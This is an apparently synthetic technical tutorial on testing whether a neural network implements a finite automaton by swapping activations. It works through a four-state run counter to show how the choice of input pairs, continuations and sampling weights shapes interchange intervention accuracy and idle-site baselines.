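# Choosing Counterfactual Input Pairs and Reading Partial Scores When Testing Whether a Network Implements a Finite Automaton

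## Automata, swapped activations and the score

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time; the current state and the symbol determine the next state. An automaton needs two states to check whether a string of digits contains an even number of ones, and a few more to count how many times in a row a symbol has just occurred, up to some limit. A neural network can learn either task. Its correct answers alone do not show whether it carries something equivalent to the automaton's state from symbol to symbol or works another way, for instance by going back over the whole input at every step.

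Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms trained networks run, test whether a network implements an automaton by swapping its internal activity (the numbers that its layers compute). They record this activity on one input, copy part of it into a run on a second input, and check whether the output matches the automaton's prediction. The usual score is the share of swaps for which it does. This score depends on both the network and the choice of input pairs, because some automaton states are rarer than others and many swaps should leave the output unchanged. Few published studies apply the method to automata directly; most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, logic and counting tasks.

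### The run counter

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a start state, and a transition function δ that gives the next state δ(q, x) for every state q and symbol x. The automata used here also have an output function λ, which assigns an output to each state. We write δ*(q, w) for the state that the automaton reaches from q after reading the whole string w.

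The run counter is an automaton small enough to work through by hand. It has four states, 0 to 3, starts in 0, and reads the symbols a and b:

δ(q, a) = min(q + 1, 3), δ(q, b) = 0

Each a moves the automaton up one state until it reaches state 3, where it stays if it reads more a's. A b returns it to state 0 from any state. Starting from state 0, it passes through states 1, 0, 1 and 2 on the string abaa.

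Suppose the inputs are random strings in which each symbol is independently a with probability 0.2 or b with probability 0.8. The counter is in state 0 when the last symbol was b (probability 0.8), in state 1 when the last two were ba (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), in state 2 when the last three were baa (0.032), and in state 3 when the last three were aaa (0.008). These probabilities hold at every position from the third symbol on, so state 0 is a hundred times as common as state 3 at those positions.

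A network can learn the run counter with either of two outputs. With the *state readout*, it outputs the current state, 0, 1, 2 or 3. With the *alarm readout*, it outputs only whether the state is 3. The alarm readout is much less informative, because the right answer is "no" at 99.2% of positions and the output doesn't distinguish states 0, 1 and 2 until more symbols arrive.

A deterministic automaton is easier to test because the symbols read so far determine its state, so the experimenter always knows which state the network should represent. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) deals with a harder case. It tests discrete state descriptions of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) against a known random process whose visible symbols do not always reveal the hidden state, so even an ideal predictor can only assign a probability to each state.

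### One swap, step by step

The *base* is the input whose run the experimenter alters, and the *source* is the input that supplies the activity. Each has a *prefix*, the part the network reads before the swap. The base also has a *continuation*, the symbols the network reads after the swap, which may be empty. The *site* is the hypothesized location of the automaton's state in the network. It consists of a layer, a position in the sequence, and often a subspace, meaning some of the directions in the activity vector at that layer and position.

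A site needs an *alignment*, which states how its activity corresponds to the automaton's state. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. It defines an alignment as a set of network components for each variable of the algorithm, plus a map from the activity of those components to the variable's values. For the run counter, the map goes from activity vectors to the numbers 0 to 3. It may send many vectors to one state, since the prefixes b, ab and aab all end in state 0 and may leave different activity at the site. It cannot send one vector to two states, so no alignment exists at a site where two prefixes that end in different states leave identical activity. The map also covers only activity that some real input produces, so arbitrary numbers written into the site may not correspond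 to any state. This is a reason to copy activity from a source run instead, because that activity does correspond to a state.

An *interchange intervention* on the run counter then goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the source prefix, say bbaa, and save the activity at the site. The automaton is in state 2.
2. Run the network on the base prefix, say aab, and at its last symbol overwrite the site with the saved activity. The automaton was in state 0 there.
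3. Let the network read the base continuation, say a single a, and record its output.
4. Put the automaton through the same change, with its state set to 2 before it reads a. It moves to state 3.

Under the state readout, the correct answer is 1 without the swap, and the predicted answer with the swap is 3. Under the alarm readout, the swap changes the prediction from "no" to "yes". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the output predicted for the swap the counterfactual label. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had already described the swap using the same terms, source and base.

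Published experiments on sequences use the same method. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) defines a variable called Count as the number of items shown so far minus the number of responses given. A prefix with two items and a prefix with three items and one response both have a Count of 2, just as two different strings can put the run counter in the same state. In an arithmetic task from the same work, the running total after "3+5=8," is 8. If the experimenter substitutes a total of 3 at the comma, the continuation should read "+2=5" instead of "+2=10".

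The base prefix is absent from the prediction. Write q_s for the state at the end of the source prefix and c for the base continuation, and the predicted output is

λ(δ*(q_s, c))

The swap has replaced the base state, so the automaton has no further use for it. For the state readout, a few continuations give these predictions:

| Base continuation | Source state 0 | Source state 1 | Source state 2 | Source state 3 |
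|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The alarm readout is "yes" wherever the table has a 3. A b in the continuation also erases the source state, so the prediction then depends only on the symbols after that b.

The network may still use the base state if information about the base prefix reaches the output by a route that bypasses the site. Whether such a route exists depends on the architecture and on how much the experimenter copies. A simple recurrent network passes one hidden vector from each symbol to the next. If the site is that entire vector, the swap removes all information about the base prefix, so the altered run is identical to an ordinary run on the source prefix followed by the base continuation. The test can then fail only where the network gets that ordinary input wrong,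 so it measures accuracy and provides little evidence about how the network stores the state. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found something similar in GPT-2 small, a language model they had trained to add three numbers. A hypothesis whose only internal variable was the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, and they call it trivial.

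With a smaller site, information from the base input can bypass the swap in two ways. The rest of the same vector keeps its base values, and in a transformer, later positions can also attend directly to earlier positions, which still hold activity from the base prefix. For example, a network might not use the site at all and instead recount from the last three symbols each time. After the swap described above, it would compute its output from a, b, a and return 1, whatever the experimenter had copied in.

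A similar explanation may apply to the results in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), the published case closest to the run counter. The paper aligned two types of transformer, both trained on counting tasks, with two candidate programs. In one program, the variable for a running count scored between 0.11 and 0.13. In the other, which leaves the information spread over the context, the variable for the value of an input scored between 0.80 and 0.98. Networks that recount instead of carrying a state forward would be expected to produce this pattern, but a low score at the chosen sites cannot rule out a count stored elsewhere.

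### From single swaps to a score

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the automaton predicts. For N swaps, where swap i has source state q_i and base continuation c_i,

IIA = (1/N) Σ_i 1[network's output after swap i = λ(δ*(q_i, c_i))]

and the bracket counts 1 if the two sides agree and 0 if they do not.

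Papers differ in which input pairs they include in the score. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, average over every combination of base and source inputs. That is possible for a toy problem, but the run counter with prefixes of ten symbols and continuations of three already requires 1,024 × 1,024 × 8 swaps, about 8.4 million, so in practice experimenters sample. Pîslar and colleagues use a dataset of chosen pairs in their formula instead of the full set.

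Both are special cases of a general measure in *Causal Abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues build from three ingredients:

- a similarity function, which compares the state of the network after an intervention, translated into the algorithm's terms, with the state of the algorithm after the matching intervention;
- a probability distribution over interventions;
- a statistic that turns the many similarity values into one number.

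Their example shows how different this score can be from a percentage of correct answers. They compare ordinary addition with a cruder model that adds only multiples of ten, using the absolute difference between the results as the similarity function and averaging over all inputs with equal weight. The score is 4.5, because the two models differ by ten whenever the final digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. If they had used the maximum instead of the average, as Beckers and colleagues proposed earlier, the score would have been 10.

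IIA sets similarity to 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and uses the average as its statistic, but it leaves the distribution over interventions open. Pîslar and colleagues write that the theory "does not specify *which* interventions should be evaluated". *Causal Abstraction* treats the distribution as something to adapt to the purpose, because some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation for safety reasons while for others it matters less. For example, if the distribution allows only swaps in which base and source are the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy.

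Even a plain average over all inputs assumes an input distribution, and that choice affects the score. Weighting every string of a's and b's equally makes a and b equally likely, which puts the run counter in state 3 one time in eight, compared with one in 125 under its ordinary inputs. The same network, with the same site and alignment, can therefore get quite different scores under the two distributions, and neither score is a mistake. *PLOT* (2026), a method for locating variables inside networks, defines IIA as a fraction of the pairs evaluated. It treats a high value as support for the hypothesis on those pairs, not as proof that the network implements the algorithm exactly.

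IIA has another limit. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the score uses only the high-level model's output, not its variables or mechanisms. Suppose a site stores only whether the state is 3. Under the alarm readout with an empty continuation, that site can pass every swap, although it cannot distinguish states 0, 1 and 2. The continuation `a` exposes part of the fault, because source state 2 should then set off the alarm and source states 0 and 1 should not. The continuation `aa` separates 1 from 0. The state readout would expose all these missing distinctions at once.

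### Finding the site by training

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for the automaton's state in combinations of neurons, since a network may not keep that state in a separate group of neurons. DAS rotates the activity vector into a new set of axes, swaps the coordinates along some of those axes between source and base, and rotates the result back before the network continues. Training adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs after the swap as close as possible to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. The paper shows why the rotation matters with a toy network that computes whether two inputs are both 1, and whose two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Copying the first neuron's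 value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives an output of about −0.26, which counts as "no", although the algorithm predicts "yes". Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees before swapping the first coordinate gives the predicted "yes". The experimenter must choose how many coordinates to swap in the original DAS, but Boundless DAS, from Wu and colleagues, learns that number too.

In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, while the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. Those scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation. In small untrained networks with random weights, DAS could not raise the score above chance. The score did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because such a large random network gave the search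 more to exploit. A high score from a trained alignment is therefore stronger evidence when it holds up on fresh pairs.

Training a rotation of the activations does not always produce a high score. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic, with pairs chosen so that a successful swap had to change exactly one digit of the answer. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The choice of pairs affects such an experiment in two places, because some pairs train the rotation and others score it.

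## Pairs that an idle site passes

A site in a network is an *idle site* if overwriting its activity does not change the network's output. The network cannot be using such a site to carry the automaton's state, so a test of whether it does should give the site a low score. On the run counter, an idle site can still score above 0.98, because for most pairs of inputs, swapping the automaton's state does not change the automaton's output either.

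An idle site passes some pairs because the base and source are in the same state. The prefixes aab and bbab both leave the run counter in state 0, so setting its state to 0 changes nothing, whatever continuation follows. It passes other pairs because the continuation leads to the same output from two different states. With base prefix aab (state 0) and source prefix bbaa (state 2), the continuation b takes the counter to 0 from both states. Under the alarm readout, even an empty continuation gives the same output for these two prefixes, since neither state 0 nor state 2 sets off the alarm.

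Let q_b be the state at the end of the base prefix and q_s the state at the end of the source prefix. A pair with continuation c is *uninformative* if

λ(δ*(q_b, c)) = λ(δ*(q_s, c))

and *active* otherwise. If the network answers ordinary inputs correctly, an idle site passes every uninformative pair and fails every active one. Its IIA is therefore u, the share of uninformative pairs. This number depends only on the automaton, the readout and the way the experimenter draws pairs, so it is available before anyone runs the network.

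### Idle-site scores for the run counter

Suppose the experimenter uses *natural-frequency sampling*, which draws both prefixes independently from the ordinary input distribution. If state q has frequency p_q, then base and source are both in q with probability p_q², and the share of same-state pairs is the sum over all states:

Σ p_q² = 0.8² + 0.16² + 0.032² + 0.008² ≈ 0.667

Two thirds of the pairs therefore have the same state on both sides, and nearly all of these pair state 0 with itself. For an automaton with n states, the sum is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when all states are equally common. *Uniform state-pair sampling* makes each of the 16 ordered pairs of states equally likely, which lowers the same-state share to 4/16, or 0.25. Drawing uniformly from the 12 ordered pairs of distinct states lowers it to 0.

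The second cause of uninformative pairs raises the idle-site score further. These are the scores for several readouts and continuations, all from arithmetic on the example:

| Readout and continuation | Natural frequency | Uniform state pairs | Distinct state pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, empty | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0 |
| State, a | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| State, one natural symbol | 0.933 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
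| Alarm, empty | 0.984 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Alarm, a | 0.923 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Alarm, aa | 0.68 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

With the alarm readout and no continuation, an idle site passes if neither prefix sets off the alarm (probability 0.992²) or both do (0.008²), for a total probability of 0.984. A layer-by-layer scan with such pairs would therefore give scores of at least 0.98 at every layer that does nothing. Training the alignment does not remove the problem, because DAS can reach 0.984 by selecting directions that have no effect, and only 1.6% of the training pairs penalize that choice.

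The state readout does better, but sampling a one-symbol continuation from the ordinary distribution removes most of the advantage. That symbol is b 80% of the time, and b sends every state to 0. An a merges only states 2 and 3. An active pair therefore needs two different states and an a, and only 6.7% of the tests meet both conditions. Any idle site would pass the other 93.3%. Even when every pair has distinct states, an idle site scores 0.833 here, so choosing the states carefully does not compensate for a poorly chosen continuation.

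### Continuations that separate states

In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that describes which continuations are useful. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same output after both. A finite automaton can recognize a set of strings exactly when the prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Any two different states of that automaton therefore have at least one *distinguishing continuation*, which leads to different outputs from the two states.

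The alarm readout recognizes the strings that end in aaa. It has four classes, which match the run counter's four states, so every pair of states has a distinguishing continuation under either readout:

| States | State readout | Alarm readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | empty, a, aa | aa |
| 0 and 2 | empty, a, aa | a, aa |
| 0 and 3 | empty, a, aa | empty, a, aa |
| 1 and 2 | empty, a | a |
| 1 and 3 | empty, a | empty, a |
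| 2 and 3 | empty | empty |

Every other continuation contains a b or at least three a's, so it separates no states. If the experimenter uses three-symbol continuations and scores only the final output, every pair is uninformative and an idle site scores 1. Longer continuations therefore do not make the test harder to pass. Scoring the output at the swap and after each later symbol avoids this, because the continuation aaa then also covers the empty continuation, a and aa.

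The alarm readout makes it especially hard to test whether the network distinguishes state 0 from state 1. Pairs of these states make up 77% of the distinct-state pairs under natural-frequency sampling, but only the continuation aa separates them, and two symbols sampled at their natural frequencies are both a only 4% of the time. The tester therefore has to choose aa deliberately.

Some automata have states that no continuation can separate. Suppose the counter went up to 4 and the alarm sounded in states 3 and 4. Both states would give "yes", and both would go to 4 on an a and to 0 on a b, so no swap between them could be active. The experimenter should merge such states before drawing pairs, since the output cannot show whether the network distinguishes them.

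### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the theorem into two behavioural tests of trained networks. The tests compare a network's outputs after different prefixes without examining its internal activity, so they cannot show where a state is stored, but they require the same choice of prefixes and continuations. In the study's automata, each state determines which next symbols are valid, and a continuation distinguishes two states if it is valid from one and invalid from the other.

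They illustrate a test that almost any model passes with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is valid as long as its column has room. With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a valid next move in more than 99% of states, even though it uses no information about the board. For one pair of boards they work through, the shortest continuation that distinguishes the boards has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish them.

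For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two prefixes that reach the same state. They drew the state uniformly, chose a prefix length, and took two random walks backwards from the state to get two different prefixes. They then generated 30 continuations from the network after one prefix, using only symbols to which it gave a probability above 0.01. The pair failed if the network gave any symbol in those continuations a probability of 0.01 or less when they followed the other prefix.

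The *distinction* test draws two different states uniformly and a prefix for each. The true distinguishing continuations come from a search of all continuations of up to five symbols. Recall is the share of these that also separate the two prefixes for the network. Precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

| Training routes | Next turn valid | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
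|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks almost always predicted a valid next turn. The network trained on random walks also distinguished different states, but it scored 50% on the full compression test, so it often treated two routes to the same state as if they led to different states. It scored 100% on compression with one-symbol continuations, so the failures appeared only with longer ones.

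The scores also depend on the probability threshold. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised the random-walk network's compression precision to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11. A network that accepts nearly every continuation accepts nearly the same ones after any two prefixes. The Connect-4 model with equal probabilities is the extreme case, since it would pass every compression test and has a distinction recall of 0. An idle site has the same pattern of results under swaps, passing all same-state pairs and failing all active ones.

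Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the threshold is arbitrary. They avoid using one by searching for a valid sequence of chess moves after which the network's top-ranked next move is illegal. All of their chess networks had such sequences. Their results also show that the choice of continuation matters a great deal. One network, trained on next-token prediction with ten million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the legal moves that the network ranked most likely. The figure was 67% against random legal moves and 97% against an opponent that chose moves to provoke an error.

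Continuations can also measure how wrong a state is. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write a chess position after reading the moves, then checked what fraction of four-move continuations from the written position were also valid from the true one. The average fell from about 0.6 after five moves to 0.015 for the longest games, which they cut at 50 moves. They point out that this score shrinks quickly as continuations get longer. If each step stays valid with the same probability p, a continuation of m steps is valid with probability p^m. In their setting, a longer continuation gives an error more chances to show, whereas the run counter's state stops depending on its earlier state within three symbols.

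Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, applied compression and distinction to a network's neurons. Their transformers tracked one of 60 states and wrote out each intermediate state as text. They measured compression as the overlap between the sets of active neurons for two prompts that led to the same next state, and distinction as one minus that overlap for prompts that led to different states. Both measures averaged close to 1. This is an easier test than the Manhattan one, because the previous state is already written in the text and the network only has to combine it with one new symbol. When they replaced the last written state with a wrong one, accuracy fell to 0.017. Neuron overlap is also only a correlation, so it does not show that the network would give the right output after a swap.

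### What same-state pairs can still show

The compression failures are a reason to keep some same-state pairs. The automaton treats all histories that end in the same state alike, but a network may not.

Suppose a network solves the run counter by storing the position of the most recent b and subtracting it from the current position. After baa, it stores 1 and computes 3 − 1 = 2. After bbbaa, it stores 3 and computes 5 − 3 = 2. Both answers are correct, since both prefixes end in state 2. But if the experimenter copies the stored 3 from the longer run into the shorter one, the network computes 3 − 3 = 0. The automaton predicts that the answer will stay 2, so the failure shows that the site encodes the two histories differently. The same network would pass every swap between prefixes of equal length, because the position of the last b then determines the state in the same way in both runs.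 Same-state pairs are therefore useful only if their histories differ in ways the network might record.

Success on these pairs means little without success on active ones. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an alignment for the language spoken in a city, using Llama-3.1-8B. Its overall IIA on held-out pairs was 14.3%. When they grouped cities by which swaps succeeded, they found an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98%, while swaps between languages failed. They conclude that the subspace captures a few coarse language clusters instead of language in general. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer "English" unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on the language answer would also succeed within each language and fail across languages.

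### Keeping only active pairs

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs for which the automaton predicts a changed output. An idle site then scores 0. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used this design for language models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. Their source prompt might use the labels "true" and "false" while the base prompt uses "cat" and "dog" for the same two classes. They chose pairs so that the predicted answer always differed from the base answer, such as "cat" instead of "dog". They called the share of successful changes the flip rate.

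Because the labels differ, a wrong answer also helps show how the swap failed. In layers 1 to 17 of Gemma-7B, swaps mostly left the answer at "dog", as they would at an idle site. In layers 18 to 20, the flip rate reached at least 70% in nearly all settings. In later layers, the network increasingly answered "true", which is the source's own output and a sign that the swap had copied a finished answer. Including many uninformative pairs would have raised the early layers' scores and made this pattern harder to see.

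Testing only active pairs can miss a failure when there are only two possible outputs. Under the alarm readout, the expected output for every active pair is the opposite of the original output. A swap that always reversed the alarm, whatever the source state, would therefore score 1 on those pairs, even though it would score 0 on the pairs left out. The filter also removes every same-state pair, which removes the evidence about shared codes.

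Filtering for active pairs also changes which states the test covers. With the alarm readout and an empty continuation, every active pair has state 3 on one side. Filtering natural pairs takes about 63,000 draws to yield 1,000 active pairs. Choosing states and continuations directly avoids most of those draws, but the result no longer describes ordinary inputs.

### Reporting active and inactive pairs separately

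Reporting two separate scores keeps the evidence that the filter discards. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in multimodal models, 384 swaps between different runs changed 13 answers but never produced the predicted one. In a control that copied each run's activity back into itself, the model kept its original answer in all 128 trials. A single score that counted the control's kept answers as successes would have been 25%, all of it from trials in which nothing should change. The 384 swaps also reuse only 16 pairs of inputs, so they amount to far fewer than 384 independent tests.

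A self-swap mainly checks that the copying procedure works. A stronger inactive control changes something about the source that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, built several of these for language models that judge whether a claim is true, false or unknown given an assumption. To test a site for the claim's polarity (whether it contains a negation), they paired inputs in the following ways:

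- If the source differs only in the claim's polarity, the answer should reverse.
- If the source differs only in the assumption's polarity, the answer should stay the same, even though the source's own answer is reversed.
- If both polarities differ, the answer should reverse, even though source and base have the same answer.
- If the base assumption concerns a different event from the claim, the answer should remain "unknown".

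An idle site fails on pairs where the answer should reverse. A site that always reverses the answer fails on pairs where it should stay the same, and a site that copies the source's answer fails wherever that answer differs from the predicted one. Doan and colleagues report the lowest score across the controls, because the average could be high even if one control failed. For Qwen3-8B, this minimum reached 88.1% for the claim's polarity and 70.2% for the assumption's.

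The run counter allows similar controls. With base state 0, source state 2 and the state readout, the continuation a should change the answer from 1 to 3, while ba should leave it at 1. Separate scores require enough pairs of each kind and don't give a single number for comparing networks. The minimum score does, but it tends to fall as the experimenter adds small groups of pairs, because one of them will score low by chance.

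### Rescaling the score

A different way to get one number is to subtract the idle-site baseline:

rescaled score = (IIA − u) / (1 − u)

An idle site in an otherwise accurate network now scores 0, and a perfect site scores 1. With the alarm readout and no continuation, an IIA of 0.99 becomes 0.37 for natural-frequency pairs and 0.97 for uniform state pairs.

The formula assumes that the network passes all uninformative pairs. Let s_act and s_un be its scores on active and uninformative pairs. Then IIA = (1 − u)s_act + u·s_un, and

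rescaled score = s_act − (u / (1 − u))(1 − s_un)

When u = 0.984, u / (1 − u) is 62, so each 1% of uninformative pairs that a site fails lowers its rescaled score by 0.62. A site that passes every active pair but fails 1% of the uninformative ones therefore scores 0.38, the same as a site that passes every uninformative pair but only 38% of the active ones. Neither the original nor the rescaled score distinguishes these two sites, although the first carries the state almost perfectly and the second usually fails to.

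Rescaling doesn't add evidence. A thousand natural pairs contain only about 16 active ones, so at an IIA of 0.99, rescaling raises the standard error from 0.003 to 0.2.

The network's ordinary mistakes can also lower the score. Wu and colleagues tested their alignment on 1,000 inputs that the language model had answered wrongly and found that IIA dropped significantly, though it stayed far above the model's accuracy of zero on those inputs. If a network gives the wrong alarm on 1% of inputs, regardless of state, an idle site scores 0.974 on natural pairs instead of 0.984, which the formula converts to −0.61. Restricting the test to inputs that the network answers correctly avoids the problem but leaves out inputs on which the network may work differently. The alternative is to measure the baseline instead of calculating it, by running each base input without a swap and counting how often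 the output already matches the prediction for the swap.

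## How base and source prefixes are drawn

Correcting for an idle site still leaves a single average over many kinds of swap. A network may pass every swap between common states and fail every swap that involves a rare one, and the average then depends on how often the rare state comes up. To separate the network's behaviour from the experimenter's draw, let M(q_b, q_s) be the share of swaps that succeed when the base prefix ends in state q_b and the source prefix ends in state q_s. The *pair matrix* is the table of these values, with 16 cells for the run counter. If w(q_b, q_s) is the probability of drawing that combination, then

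IIA = Σ w(q_b, q_s) M(q_b, q_s)

where the sum runs over all cells and the weights add up to 1. As long as each cell keeps the same mix of prefixes and continuations, the sampling scheme affects the score only through these weights.

### Weights for typical runs and for the whole automaton

Natural-frequency sampling weights each pair of base and source states by the product of the two states' frequencies, so the pair of state 0 with itself has a weight of 0.64 and the pair of state 3 with itself has a weight of 0.000064. Uniform state-pair sampling gives every pair a weight of 1/16, as does drawing the base and source states independently and uniformly. A mixed scheme takes base prefixes from ordinary inputs and draws only the source state uniformly, so a pair's weight is a quarter of its base state's frequency.

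Two faulty networks show how much the choice matters. The first solves the run counter correctly except that its count stops at 2, so it treats state 3 as state 2. Under the state readout with an empty continuation, a swap in this network fails exactly when the source is in state 3, because the automaton predicts 3 and the network outputs 2. The second network answers all ordinary inputs correctly, but it records state 3 in a flag outside the site, and the flag overrides the count. A swap leaves the flag at its base-run value, so the swap fails whenever exactly one of the two prefixes is in state 3.

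| Sampling scheme | Weight of a cell | Count stops at 2 | State 3 in a separate flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | p_b × p_s | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Natural base, uniform source | p_b / 4 | 0.75 | 0.746 |
| Uniform state pairs | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Distinct state pairs | 1/12, or 0 for the same state | 0.75 | 0.5 |

For the first network, the score of 0.992 means that if someone swaps the state between two ordinary inputs, the automaton predicts the result 99.2% of the time. The score of 0.75 means that the network has three of the automaton's four states. A researcher who wants to use the automaton to predict ordinary behaviour needs the 0.992 score. But a network that never sounds the alarm would also score 0.992 under the alarm readout, so anyone who relies on the alarm needs the 0.75 score.

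Both kinds of weight are partly arbitrary. Natural weights depend on the inputs. If a and b become equally likely, state 3 is more common and the first network's score falls from 0.992 to 0.875. With uniform weights, the score depends on how the experimenter writes the automaton. Splitting state 0 into two equivalent states raises the network's score to 0.8, because the network then has four of the five states. Merging equivalent states beforehand prevents this, but the score still counts every state equally, regardless of its importance.

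Some transitions can be tested more often than others even when states are drawn uniformly. The run counter has eight transitions, one for each combination of state and symbol, and a one-symbol continuation tests one of them. The network whose count stops at 2 fails when an a follows state 2 or state 3. If the experimenter draws the source state uniformly but draws the next symbol from ordinary inputs, that symbol is an a only 20% of the time, and the network scores 0.9. If all eight transitions are equally likely, the network scores 0.75. If the state and the symbol both occur at their natural frequencies, it scores 0.992 again.

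### How far two schemes can disagree

Let w and v be the weights of two sampling schemes. Their scores differ by Σ (w − v) M. Every value of M lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is greatest when M is 1 in the cells where w exceeds v and 0 in all others. It can therefore never exceed the *total variation distance* between the two schemes:

TV(w, v) = ½ Σ |w − v|

Natural-frequency sampling gives only three cells more weight than the 1/16 they get under uniform-pair sampling. They are the pair of state 0 with itself, at 0.64, and the two ordered pairs of states 0 and 1, at 0.128 each. Their combined excess is 0.5775 + 2 × 0.0655, or about 0.71, so the same network can score up to about 71 percentage points higher under one scheme than under the other.

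To reach this limit, a site would have to pass in those three cells and fail in the other 13. That is unlikely, because it would then fail even when both prefixes are in state 1. But a site that handles all swaps among states 0 and 1 and fails on everything else comes close, scoring 0.92 under natural frequencies and 0.25 under uniform pairs. The network whose count stops at 2 has a gap of 0.24. Its failures depend only on the source state, and for any such network the gap can be at most 0.55, the distance between the two distributions of source states.

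The distance is known before the experiment, and it also helps in comparing published scores. If two schemes are 0.05 apart, a ten-point difference between two scores can't come from the weights alone.

If a sample covers every cell, the experimenter can change the weights afterwards, either by estimating M cell by cell or by multiplying each swap by v/w. It is better to draw uniform pairs and calculate the natural-frequency score from them than to do the reverse, because the multipliers are much smaller. The largest is about 10, for the pair of state 0 with itself. Converting a natural-frequency sample to a uniform-pair score requires a multiplier of 977 for the pair of state 3 with itself, which comes up only once in 15,625 natural draws.

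Reweighting cannot make up for a cell that contains no pairs. About one in five natural samples of 100 pairs has no prefix in state 3. Seven of the 16 cells are then empty, so the score under uniform pairs could lie anywhere in a range 0.44 wide.

### Drawing a prefix that reaches a chosen state

Sampling state pairs uniformly requires prefixes that end in each state. The simplest method is *rejection sampling*, which draws ordinary inputs and discards them until one ends in the right state. On average, it takes 125 draws to find a prefix that ends in state 3. For a counter that goes up to 10, finding one that ends in state 10 would take almost ten million.

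A different method draws directly from the strings that reach the state. Let N_k(q) be the number of strings of length k that take the automaton from its start state to q. At length 0 there is one string, the empty one, and it ends in state 0. Each later row adds up the previous row's counts along the transitions that lead into a state:

N_(k+1)(q′) = Σ N_k(q), over all states q and symbols x with δ(q, x) = q′

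For the run counter, the first rows are:

| Length | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The sampler then builds the string from its last symbol to its first:

1. Begin at length n in the chosen state.
2. List the transitions that lead into the current state, and choose one with probability proportional to the count of the state it comes from, one row up.
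3. Write down that transition's symbol in front of the string so far, move to the state it comes from, and repeat until the length is 0.

Suppose the sampler is drawing a prefix of length 5 that ends in state 3. The last symbol must be a, and the automaton was in state 2 or state 3 before it. Each state has a count of 2 at length 4, so the sampler chooses each with probability 1/2. If it chooses state 2, the two symbols before the last must also be a's, and the automaton was in state 0 at length 2. The strings bb and ab both reach that state and are equally likely, which gives bbaaa and abaaa. If the sampler chooses state 3, it then chooses between states 2 and 3 at length 3. One string reaches each, which gives baaaa and aaaaa. Each of the four prefixes therefore has probability 1/4.

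This works for any automaton because the probability of a string is a product of ratios N_(k−1)/N_k, in which every count except the first and last cancels. This leaves 1/N_n for the chosen state, which is the same for every string. Choosing the transitions with equal probability instead would make some strings more likely than others. For a string of length 4 that ends in state 0, the previous state can be any of the four, with counts of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Only aaab passes through state 3, and equal choices would produce it a quarter of the time instead of an eighth.

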